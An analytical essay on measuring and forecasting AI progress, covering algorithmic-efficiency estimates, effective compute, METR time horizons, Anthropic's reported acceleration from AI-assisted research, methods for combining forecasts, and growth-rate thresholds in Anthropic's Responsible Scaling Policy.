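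If Anthropic's faster growth continues, the industry frontier could speed up later even if no company's own growth speeds up further. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share increased, total revenue for frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. A capability frontier changes more abruptly than total revenue because it depends only on the highest score. At 23 points a year from Fable 5's score in June, Anthropic would have reached about 168 by early September, roughly level with GPT-6 Astra. The frontier's growth after that point is therefore a better test of an industry-wide speed-up than its growth over the preceding year.

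Anthropic may also provide more evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a company analysis of the speed of progress "in the coming weeks". The most useful addition would be AECI scores and training dates for internal models from before October 2025, so that outsiders could compare internal models from before and after the break.

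## Explaining the gap between capability growth and compute growth

Matching units, dates and models removes much of the disagreement between compute series and capability series, but a gap remains. New models usually do better than older ones trained with the same compute, so the best models would keep improving for a while even if training runs stopped growing. Researchers attribute most of this improvement to algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods cut the training compute needed for a given capability.

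### Effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same model with the methods of some earlier date. It equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the yearly growth factors multiply as well:

$$\text{growth in effective compute} = \text{growth in training compute} \times \text{growth in algorithmic efficiency}$$

If training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude (0.70 + 0.48). If efficiency instead grows 6x, effective compute grows 30x a year, or 1.48 orders of magnitude. After three years, effective compute is eight times larger in the second case than in the first.

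Analysts can't observe effective compute directly, so they have to infer it from capability. This requires an estimate of how much a given increase in compute raises capability when the methods stay the same.

### How the 6x estimate works

Ho and colleagues write a model's capability $C$ as

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $F$ is training compute, $k$ is the capability gained each time compute rises by a factor of 2.718, and $b$ measures the quality of the methods. They estimated $k$ within three families of Meta's language models: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Models in a family share data and methods and differ mainly in size, so a difference in capability between them should come from compute. With four models in each family, the average $k$ was 0.168.

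They then calculated $b$ for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 units a year at the capability frontier. They left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, because the compute figure for a distilled model omits the compute used to train the larger one. If $b$ rises by 0.297 and capability stays fixed, $\ln F$ must fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls by a factor of $e^{1.77}$, or about 6, each year.

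The 0.168 figure is the capability gain per unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, so a tenfold rise in compute adds 0.387 units of capability, or about 9 ECI points. Mistaking 0.168 for the gain from a tenfold rise would give an efficiency gain of 59x a year instead of 6x.

At $k = 0.168$, compute growth of 5x a year adds 0.27 units of capability a year. Better methods add another 0.297, for a total of 0.57, which is close to the frontier's observed rise of 0.55 units a year. So on these central values, compute and methods contributed about equally.

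With the same value of $k$, the paper's conversion from capability to time horizon, which uses a factor of 3.69, implies that the horizon grows as effective compute to the power 3.69 × 0.168, or about 0.62.

| Growth in effective compute | Growth in time horizon | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year (training compute only) | 2.7x | 254 days |
| 15x a year | 5.4x | 151 days |
| 30x a year | 8.2x | 120 days |

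This step is still needed even though METR's horizons grew 17x a year after 2024 and effective compute may have grown 15x, because the similarity may be a coincidence. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, reports a similar match, at about 10x a year, between horizons, effective compute and AI companies' revenue, and tentatively attributes it to coincidence.

### What the residual absorbs

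Rearranging the formula shows how the efficiency estimate depends on everything else. If capability rises by $\Delta C$ a year and training compute grows by a factor $G$, then

$$\ln(\text{efficiency growth}) = \frac{\Delta C}{k} - \ln G$$

The efficiency estimate is what remains after accounting for the other terms, so it includes every error in them. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

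| Input changed | Implied efficiency gain a year |
|---|---|
| None ($\Delta C$ = 0.55, $k$ = 0.168, $G$ = 5) | 5.3x |
| $\Delta C$ = 0.45 or 0.67 (the paper's 95% interval) | 2.9x or 10.8x |
| $G$ = 4 or 6 (Epoch AI's 90% interval) | 6.6x or 4.4x |
| $k$ = 0.20 or 0.12 (highest and lowest family) | 3.1x or 20x |

The value of $k$ affects the estimate most. The paper's values of $k$ for LLaMA and LLaMA 2 imply efficiency gains of 5x and 4x a year, but its value for LLaMA 3.1 implies 20x. The researchers were suspicious of LLaMA 3.1 but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their overall range of 1x to 50x runs from the bottom of the lowest family's interval to the top of the highest family's. Each family's interval treats $k$ as known, so the range isn't an ordinary confidence interval around 6x.

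Other ways of estimating $k$ don't narrow the range much. Fitting a single line through every model with a known compute figure gives $k = 0.22$ and an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, with a 95% interval from 1.1x to 6.5x. This $k$ is probably too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the estimate includes the effects of both. A regression on compute and release date together gives a gain of 20x a year, with an interval from 7x to 40x, but here too the effects are hard to separate, because compute rose over time.

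Benchmark errors also enter the residual. If developers' tuning to benchmarks inflated the newest scores by 0.12 units over two years, the yearly efficiency factor would be about 1.4 times too high. Time horizons have the same problem. With compute growing 5x a year, a horizon that doubles every 207 days implies yearly efficiency growth of 1.4x, while doubling every 131 days implies 4.5x and every 89 days implies 20x.

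### Why catch-up estimates are higher

Published estimates of efficiency growth range from about 3x to 60x a year, partly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated about 3x a year. It predates the first reasoning models, so its estimate is a better guide to past progress than to the current rate. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, estimated catch-up progress at 16x to 60x a year.

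Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability level that an earlier model reached. To measure it, an analyst picks an old result and looks for later, smaller models that match it. The 6x estimate instead compares models that were at the capability frontier when they came out.

Ho and colleagues also tried a catch-up calculation. They divided capability into overlapping bands and tracked the models that entered each band with less compute than any before them. The compute needed to reach a band fell by a median of about 10x per year, ranging from 2x in bands close to the frontier to 400x in the band that contains Claude 2.

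The width of the bands alone could produce much of this apparent efficiency gain. Each band covers 0.3 units, and with unchanged methods a model at the top needs about six times as much compute as one at the bottom. A later model near the bottom of a band can therefore look about six times as efficient as an earlier one near the top, even if methods haven't improved.

Short intervals exaggerate the rate further. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. This difference between two developers' training runs doesn't repeat every month, but annualizing it as if it did gives an efficiency gain of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million times, a year.

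A modest one-off difference can make a true improvement rate of 6x a year look like one in the MIRI range. Suppose methods improve 6x a year, but the first model to reach some level used twice the compute that the best methods of its day required, because its developer was in a hurry. Suppose also that the smaller model that matches it needs 1.7 times less compute because it learns from a larger model's outputs. Together these make a one-off factor of 3.4.

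| Time between the two models | Measured saving | Apparent rate a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8.3x | 69x |
| 1 year | 20x | 20x |
| 2 years | 122x | 11x |

Some evidence fits this explanation. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the highest $b$ at each date instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose from 6x to 9x a year. Picking the most efficient model each time raises the rate even without a change of method. The evidence on distillation is less clear. Adding known distilled models to the main analysis gave about 5x a year, so they didn't raise the frontier estimate, but developers often don't say whether a model is distilled.

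The catch-up rates are useful for predicting when smaller developers will match today's best models, but they generally don't belong in a calculation of frontier effective compute. Multiplying them by 5x gives growth of 80x to 300x a year, which at $k = 0.168$ would raise capability by 0.74 to 0.96 units a year, well above the measured 0.55. But if $k$ is 0.12, the lower end fits, because 80x growth would add 0.53 units. The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions and partly about the slope $k$, which is estimated from a dozen models.

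### When efficiency gains depend on scale

All these estimates assume that a better method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Ho and colleagues point out that progress could raise $k$ as well as $b$, which would make the saving larger at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. They didn't have enough frontier models at different scales to test this.

Suppose that a new method raises $k$ by 10% and that the old and new methods perform equally well at $F_0$ FLOP. The saving at a larger scale $F$ is then

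$$\left(\frac{F}{F_0}\right)^{1 - 1/1.1}$$

If $F_0$ is 10²⁰, the method cuts compute by a factor of 1.2 at 10²¹ FLOP and 2.8 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A researcher testing it on small models would conclude that it saves little compute.

Scale dependence also makes the two terms of the identity harder to separate. A developer that adopted this method once and then kept enlarging its models would show rising algorithmic efficiency every year without any new ideas. Some of the measured efficiency growth would then result from compute growth, and would slow if compute growth slowed. With a fixed $k$, by contrast, methods would keep adding about 0.3 units a year on a constant compute budget.

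### Models with both a score and a compute figure

Estimating efficiency requires models with both a benchmark score and a compute figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish compute figures, so the sample consists mostly of open or older models and leaves out many of the most capable closed models. The value of $k$ comes entirely from Meta's models, but Ho and colleagues apply it to models that other companies trained with different data and methods.

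The missing models could bias the result in either direction. If the best closed models at the end of a two-year series are 0.15 units ahead of the sample because of better methods, the true efficiency gain is about 9x a year instead of 6x. But if the newest model in the sample used three times as much compute as analysts estimate, the true gain is only 3.4x a year.

The two growth rates also come from different groups of models, one chosen by compute and the other by score. Most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. For the latest of these, that means compute grew by at most about 1.6x a year. Using 1.6x instead of 5x in the formula raises the efficiency estimate from 5x to at least 17x.

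Effective compute grows by $e^{0.55/0.168}$, or 26x a year, in both cases. This total depends only on capability growth and $k$, so it is more certain than the split between compute and methods. The split still matters because it determines how much capability growth would slow if training runs stopped getting larger.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

The residual also includes compute that the usual count misses. Reinforcement learning is the clearest case, because it used very little compute at first. If it takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%, a second raises it by 82%, and a third raises it by 450%. The early increases can improve a model considerably while barely affecting its training compute, so the gains are counted as algorithmic efficiency. If the count leaves out reinforcement learning altogether, the gains from the later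 increases are counted as algorithmic efficiency too.

*METR Time Horizons* argues that this is why horizons grew so fast in 2024 and 2025. Doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years makes horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been, equivalent to two extra years of progress at the old rate. According to the post, AI companies got this extra growth at almost no extra cost, because compute costs grew no faster than before. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending.

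In November 2026, METR's horizons were reportedly still doubling every 3.6 months on a new set of tasks. That counts against an early return to seven-month doubling. But the change of tasks makes the comparison weak, and the forecast still has a year to run. One reader of the post saw signs of a slowdown in the 80% horizon, which seemed to return to its earlier slope after o3.

Inference compute is the computation a model uses to produce an answer, and reasoning models use a lot of it. Training compute doesn't include it, so a developer can raise a model's score by letting it reason for longer without changing its training compute figure.

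The philosopher Toby Ord thinks increased spending on inference has been the main driver of recent capability growth. If he is right, according to the post, progress should soon return to its pre-2024 rate, because each further gain would require spending more on inference for every task, and developers can't keep multiplying that spending. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has written a response to Ord.

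Epoch AI doesn't name a main cause. It notes that more inference compute, heavier use of reinforcement learning and models that reason in writing all arrived within a few months of each other, at about the time capability growth sped up. Benchmark scores over time therefore can't show how much each one contributed.

Adding inference to the formula shows how much depends on the answer:

$$C = k \ln F + m \ln I + b$$

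Here $I$ is the inference compute for each task and $m$ is the capability gained as $I$ rises. Suppose the best models used ten times more inference compute than a year earlier, and this added 0.20 units. The 5x growth in training compute added 0.27, which leaves only 0.08 of the total 0.55 for better methods. Algorithmic efficiency would then have grown 1.6x instead of 5.3x.

A single increase in inference compute would make capability jump, and then growth would return to its old rate. But Epoch AI found both a jump and a trend two to three times as fast among reasoning models. For inference to explain the faster trend, developers would have had to keep increasing inference compute. An evaluator could test this by running old and new reasoning models with the same inference compute for each task. If most of the improvement disappeared, that would support Ord's explanation.

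Spending and computation can also change at different rates. If the price of inference falls tenfold, a developer can use ten times as much on each task for the same money. A chart of capability against cost per task would then show progress at no extra cost, while a chart of capability against inference compute would show that the developer had used ten times as much. Which chart to use depends on whether the question is what users can afford or how models improved.

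### What sped up Anthropic

When METR investigated why Anthropic's capability growth had risen to an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, it could use internal data that closely matched the terms of the identity above. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff saw historical figures for algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, along with training compute in many areas and data on how efficiently Anthropic used its chips.

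METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. If the estimate is right, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI assistance.

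A rough calculation supports METR on training compute. At $k = 0.168$, each 2.7-fold rise in compute is worth about 4 ECI points. If a point on Anthropic's own index is worth about the same as an ECI point, a 1.9x speed-up adds about 12 points a year to Anthropic's old rate. Getting those extra points from training compute alone would take an extra 20-fold increase in compute each year on top of normal growth, or roughly 100x a year in total. Even with the highest estimate of $k$, the total would be about 50x. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's total computing capacity grew by only 3.2x to 4.5x in 2025. Training compute could still have made a smaller contribution, and the calculation doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which may have given more capability per FLOP.

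Before METR's investigation, Todd suggested that the jump at Claude Mythos Preview might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain, and *Over eight months of progress in two* also considers training compute a likely factor. METR's finding concerns the acceleration since October 2025 as a whole, so one unusually large run could still have contributed to that jump.

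Anthropic attributed the Mythos gains it could identify to human research. It said it had interviewed the people involved and that the AI models available to them had not helped significantly. This is compatible with METR's 80% figure, which describes October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate of AI's help, saying that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

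In Greenblatt's model of research progress, if R&D compute stays the same, making workers more productive speeds up progress by a smaller factor. The model makes progress proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. Making everyone 12 times as productive would then speed up progress by a factor of 3.9, and speeding it up by a factor of 1.9 would require making them 3.2 times as productive.

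Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the same model to challenge METR's 80% figure. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, which gives Anthropic a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This doesn't contradict METR's finding on training compute, because R&D compute also includes experiments. But the incentive to buy more compute doesn't prove that Anthropic's R&D compute grew faster than before.

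The answer also depends on how one divides the credit. If labour and R&D compute were each 1.9 times as large as on their old trends, progress would be 1.9 times as fast. The extra labour alone would have made progress 1.42 times as fast, which is 47% of the acceleration. But counting the extra compute first gives compute 37% and leaves 63% for labour. And if Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could reasonably credit AI with all of the acceleration.

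Outsiders can't resolve this from METR's public report because Anthropic redacted parts of it, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR did list the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Even the full data might not settle the shares, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are uncertain how to read it.

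## Choosing and weighting series for a forecast

A forecaster has to decide which series to extend, over what period, and how much to trust it relative to the others, even while researchers dispute why compute and capability grow at different rates. These choices can change a one-year forecast of the time horizon by a factor of five. In November 2026, they were also relevant to whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its safety policy.

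### Matching the series to the question

| Question | Series to start with | Main weakness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What will training runs cost, and how many chips and how much power will they need? | Training compute, with chip sales and power capacity | The largest known run dates from July 2025 |
| How fast are models improving in general? | A capability index such as the ECI | It leans towards mathematics and programming, and new scores get revised |
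| How long a task can an agent finish alone? | Time horizon | The old suite has almost no tasks above 16 hours, and the new one uses different tasks |
| How much will AI change output or revenue? | Records of real work, company revenue | Companies publish their own figures, and the mix of work changes |

Compute suits the first question because training runs that use more FLOP need more money, chips and electricity. It is a weaker guide to the other questions. For example, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

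To forecast autonomy, the forecaster also has to pick a success rate. In the replies to *METR Time Horizons*, one reader suggests asking how hard it is for the user to check the result and how bad a failure would be. Software is fairly easy to check by running tests, and backups limit the damage from failures, so the 50% horizon is useful for forecasting software work. Work that nobody will check needs the 80% horizon or a higher one, and the 50% and 80% horizons don't always grow at the same speed.

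Revenue measures what customers pay, which can differ from what the work is worth to them. Todd thinks price is more likely to fall below value than to exceed it, because competition from open-source models is fierce. If so, a revenue series would understate AI's economic effect, and would also understate the growth of that effect if competition increased.

Surveys of how much AI speeds up a company's staff are among the weakest series available, even though they appear to measure AI's effect on research directly. METR reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic's summary counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence.

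### Deciding which series to trust

A series should have an inclusion rule that an outsider could apply to next month's models and get the same list as its maintainers. It should also cover the current frontier, give a similar growth rate when someone drops a few models or tasks, and have room left before saturation. It should have predicted data that the analyst held back from the fit.

No series meets every criterion in late 2026. Epoch AI's compute trend has a clear inclusion rule and hardly changes with the number of models admitted, but it covers the frontier badly. The ECI covers new releases quickly and keeps roughly the same slope when researchers drop benchmarks at random, but its newest scores are its least certain. METR's January suite had nearly run out of hard tasks by spring. Company records of real work have plenty of room left to show progress, but they include only what staff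 happened to ask the agents to do.

Poor coverage of the frontier hurts short forecasts most, because a forecast starts from the newest point. A stable series that is a year out of date can still be used for a five-year budget. The held-out test deserves the most weight for both short and long forecasts, because the other four criteria mainly help predict whether a series will pass it.

Epoch AI's April 2026 study of acceleration is a good template for that test. It required at least four or five data points before making any prediction, then measured the error on the next model and on all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. Its list of best performers included every curve that beat the overall best in at least 5% of the trials with some data removed. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test, but it gives forecasters a defensible list of curves to use.

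A curve should be tested over the same length of time as the forecast. One that predicts well at six months can do badly at two years, and there is no good way to check this yet. Epoch AI's first ECI cutoff was June 2024, so by April 2026 the study had less than two years of later data. A forecast for 2029 based on a capability series therefore relies on a curve that nobody has tested that far ahead.

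### What the choice costs

METR's January 2026 fits gave three doubling times for the horizon, depending on the start date. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If $T$ is the doubling time in days, the forecast $t$ days later is

$$h(t) = 12 \times 2^{\,t/T} \text{ hours}$$

| Doubling time (days) | Data since | September 2026 | February 2027 | February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
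| 196.5 | 2019 | 25 hours | 43 hours | 160 hours |
| 130.8 | 2023 | 37 hours | 83 hours | 570 hours |
| 88.6 | 2024 | 62 hours | 209 hours | 3,600 hours |

After one year, the forecasts range from about one to five working weeks. After two years, they range from a working month to nearly two working years.

All three rates predate METR's March 2026 fix, but the 12-hour starting point includes it. Allowing for the fix would lower the fastest one-year forecast from 209 hours to about 190, a small change compared with the gap between the rows.

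An error in the starting point matters less, relative to the choice of growth rate, as the forecast gets longer. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 6 hours, every figure in the table halves. The 130.8-day and 88.6-day rates differ by 1.3 doublings a year, so the choice between them matters as much as a twofold error at the start after nine months, and more after that.

The September column can be roughly checked against one press account, which said that models such as GPT-6 Astra, released that month, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the 130.8-day rate gave the closest forecast. The other two were off by about two-thirds of a doubling, one too high and the other too low. But this is only one data point, and METR had changed its tasks by then.

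### Forecasting a compute slowdown

Extending a trend assumes that whatever drove it will continue. Whitfill and colleagues tried to relax that assumption by linking the time horizon to research compute, so a forecaster can ask what happens if spending slows.

In their model the horizon $Y$ is some function of effective compute, $Y = F(AC)$, where $C$ is training compute and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves according to a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

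$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $E$ is the compute used for experiments, $\lambda$ is how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing by $A$ gives a growth rate proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. That rate can be steady only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, so efficiency ends up growing $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of total R&D compute $R$, then

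$$\text{growth of } Y = \varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth of } R$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in training compute with unchanged methods. The paper uses about 0.454 for $\varepsilon$ and 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. If the multiplier is constant, halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of the horizon.

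The researchers could test only whether $\varepsilon$ is constant. They compared small and large models within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the methods stay nearly the same. When they allowed each model family and benchmark its own level, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in the 30 data points, and 95% once they also adjusted for models trained on too much or too little data for their size.

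The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumes that the price of computation keeps falling at its 2018 to 2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and then slows. Models reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% success, they reach it seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

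The delays get longer if extra compute has diminishing returns. The data provide some support for this, since a curve that flattens explains 97% of the variation. With that curve, a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two. The researchers don't consider their evidence for the straight line decisive, because it comes from only two model families.

The weakest assumption is that research labour doesn't limit progress. The paper checks this by adding human researchers to the equation, and finds that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that check assumes the number of researchers grows 1.6x a year. If AI does some of the research, effective labour can grow much faster. With the paper's values and R&D compute normally growing 3.5x a year, labour would have to grow about 5.8x a year to offset a halving of compute growth.

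That is a lot, but METR's view that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up is some reason to take it seriously. In staff polls described by The Indian Express, the reported productivity gain doubled in a few months, though such polls are also weak evidence of a trend. The model's stated scope covers only periods when compute is the bottleneck, so it excludes this possibility by design.

The model also requires the horizon and research compute to grow at steady rates. In the data from 2018 to 2025, the two had nearly the same slope, but the horizon's growth has since sped up. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 10x a year, so for the model to hold, research compute would also have had to grow about 10x a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total capacity grew 3.2x to 4.5x in 2025. Either the multiplier rose or something outside the model contributed to the horizon's growth.

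So the 2033 date isn't a good central forecast. The model is more useful for estimating how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress if compute is the bottleneck. No trend line can provide that estimate.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The 3.4-month doubling in OpenAI's 2018 analysis gives a clear test, because enough time has passed. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Applying each published rate from there to July 2025 gives:

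| Rate applied | Forecast for July 2025 (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months (15 well-known systems, 2012 to 2017) | 9 × 10²⁸ | About 185 times too high |
| 5.7 months (93 systems, 2012 to 2022) | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | About 10% too high |
| 8.7 months (large models only, after 2017) | 4 × 10²⁵ | About 12 times too low |

The broadest sample gave the best forecast, partly by luck, even though it describes ordinary notable models and the question was about the largest one. The 5.7-month fit includes data up to early 2022, so less than four years of the period is a real forecast, and Grok 4 is only the largest *known* run. But both narrow samples gave forecasts that were far off, and each had looked more relevant when it came out.

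The longest period does not always give the best forecast. METR's trend since 2019 has been slower than measured progress since 2024, and the table of projections suggests it was too slow again in 2026.

Forecasts of AI's effect on research have mostly been too low. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team didn't expect a substantial acceleration. METR's later best guess for Anthropic is well above those forecasts, but the low end of its range is 1.3, so it doesn't rule them out.

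*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was one of the fastest detailed forecasts of its time. Zvi puts METR's finding several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. That comparison covers only one quantity at one company, so it doesn't show that the rest of the scenario is happening early.

*METR Time Horizons* made a more instructive error in early 2026. It calculated that horizons would reach about six months in early 2028 if they kept growing at their recent pace, and guessed that this would be enough to speed up companies' research about twofold. But METR reported a doubling at Anthropic in October 2026, when horizons were apparently closer to a week. The guess about how long horizons had to be was wrong, perhaps because people were using the models as assistants and didn't need them to work alone for months. The forecast of the horizon itself may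 still turn out to be right.

### Combining several series

A sensible combination starts by fitting each series to several defensible samples, such as those produced by Epoch AI's four ways of preparing the data. The fits often differ by more than the statistical error of any one of them, and a forecast that reports only one fit leaves out this variation.

The forecasts need a common unit before anyone averages them, and the choice of unit changes the result. For the three METR rates, averaging the one-year forecasts in hours gives 112 hours. Averaging the doubling times gives 139 days, which implies a forecast of 74 hours, and averaging the doublings per year gives 91 hours. Doublings per year is the best default, since the average in hours depends mostly on the fastest forecast.

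Weights should reflect past error, but a short record can produce silly weights. If each METR rate gets a weight proportional to one over its squared error in September 2026, the 130.8-day rate receives 92% of the total on the strength of one lucky hit. A simple remedy is to add the measurement error to the denominator:

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{e_i^2 + m^2}$$

Here $e_i$ is the past error and $m$ is the typical error in measuring the outcome, both in doublings. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 implies an $m$ of about 0.6. The weights become 24%, 51% and 25%, which gives a one-year forecast of 90 hours, compared with 91 under equal weights. So with this little evidence, the weighting hardly changes the central forecast, and a forecaster's time is better spent on the forecast's interval.

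The forecast interval should include both the variance between the samples and the variance within them. The three METR rates have a standard deviation of about 0.93 doublings a year. Combining this with the 0.6 for the starting point gives a standard deviation of 1.1 doublings after one year, and a rough 95% interval from 20 to 410 hours. This is only a rule of thumb because the three fits share most of their recent data, but it represents the uncertainty better than the interval around any single line.

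Combining different series should narrow the interval, but only to the extent that their errors are independent. If two forecasts have the same standard error $\sigma$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

With $\sigma$ at 0.8 doublings a year, using two independent series reduces the error to 0.57. If the two series have a correlation of 0.8, the error falls only to 0.76, so the second series adds almost nothing.

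The ECI and METR's horizon probably share many of their errors, since they cover many of the same models and lean towards the same checkable tasks. An ECI forecast converted into hours adds even less independent information, because the conversion rate comes from METR's horizons. It's safer to treat the two as one slightly less noisy source and to look for a second source whose errors have different causes.

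Forecasters can also check series that measure different things against each other, using a model of how they are connected. The AI Futures Project considers time horizons, coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers) and revenue together. These have no common unit, so they can't be averaged, and combining them requires assumptions about how one leads to another.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through one such chain. Suppose growth in effective compute comes from training compute at rate $c$ and from better methods at rate $s$. If total growth doubles while $c$ stays the same, the new rate for methods is $s' = c + 2s$, so

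$$\frac{s'}{s} = 2 + \frac{c}{s}$$

If methods contributed as much as compute, they must now improve three times as fast, and if they contributed twice as much, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. If labour and experimental compute matter equally for finding better methods, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, so she raises her guess for October 2026 to about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty.

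Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. The match shows that a doubling of capability growth is compatible with a very large gain in productivity. But the assumptions are so loose that a reported figure of 5 or 20 times would also have fit, so the match shouldn't narrow the interval.

### When to keep scenarios separate

Averaging works when forecasts are noisy estimates of the same future. It fails when they describe different mechanisms, only one of which will operate.

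*METR Time Horizons*, for example, gives two possible paths: the horizon either keeps doubling every 3.5 months or returns to doubling every seven as reinforcement learning becomes harder to scale up cheaply. From 12 hours in February 2026, the fast path reaches about 1,400 hours two years later, or eight working months. The slow path reaches about 130 hours, or less than one working month. Averaging the two rates gives two and a half working months, which neither path leads to, so a company that planned for it would be badly prepared either way.

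By keeping scenarios separate, a forecaster can also see what to watch. For these two, it is the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning, which should show which path is under way before the benchmark does. The post also names some larger alternatives. Models might saturate METR's and Epoch AI's benchmarks without reaching human-level generality, or compute growth might slow around 2030 because continuing it would cost trillions of dollars. Because of that possible slowdown, some people inside the labs have thought very capable AI most likely to arrive either during the build-up of chips or long after it.

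Cotra adds a scenario in which the speed-up compounds, with each generation of models accelerating work on the next. She argues that, on a naive extrapolation, this would lead to superintelligence within a year. According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence of major limits in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, and it had no confidence in this conclusion. This evidence is too weak to support a central forecast, but it is enough to give the scenario its own probability. If the scenario were blended into an average, it would appear only as a slightly steeper line.

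Revenue needs the same treatment, because total growth has risen along with Anthropic's share. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep up its own pace once it makes up most of the total. If it can, the industry has accelerated; otherwise, the recent rise was a temporary effect of the mix of companies, and a line fitted through it will be too steep.

When someone needs a single number, the forecaster can give each scenario a probability and report the resulting distribution, including its separate peaks. If the scenarios' medians are close together compared with the spread within each scenario, averaging them does no harm.

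### Growth rates in safety policy

Some AI companies have written growth rates into their safety policies, so what a company has promised to do can depend on the choice of baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research, which the company crosses if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress shows a "dramatic acceleration" that likely comes from automation.

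Dramatic acceleration means double the baseline rate of progress in overall capability. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x a year at baseline, so effective compute grows 9x a year. Doubling the rate of progress fits two years of that growth into one, so effective compute grows 81x (9 × 9) a year, or 1.91 orders of magnitude instead of 0.95.

Because the annual growth factor is squared, the result depends heavily on the baseline. An earlier version of the policy estimated that effective compute grew about 35x a year on average from 2018 to 2024, which put the doubled rate at roughly 1,000x. A company whose effective compute grew 100x in a year would pass the 81x mark, but against the 35x baseline it would be progressing only 1.3 times as fast as before.

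Anthropic has changed the definition twice in 2026. In April, it clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity, and dropped the fixed 2018 to 2024 window (Anthropic, 2026). Since July, the definition has required progress to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much.

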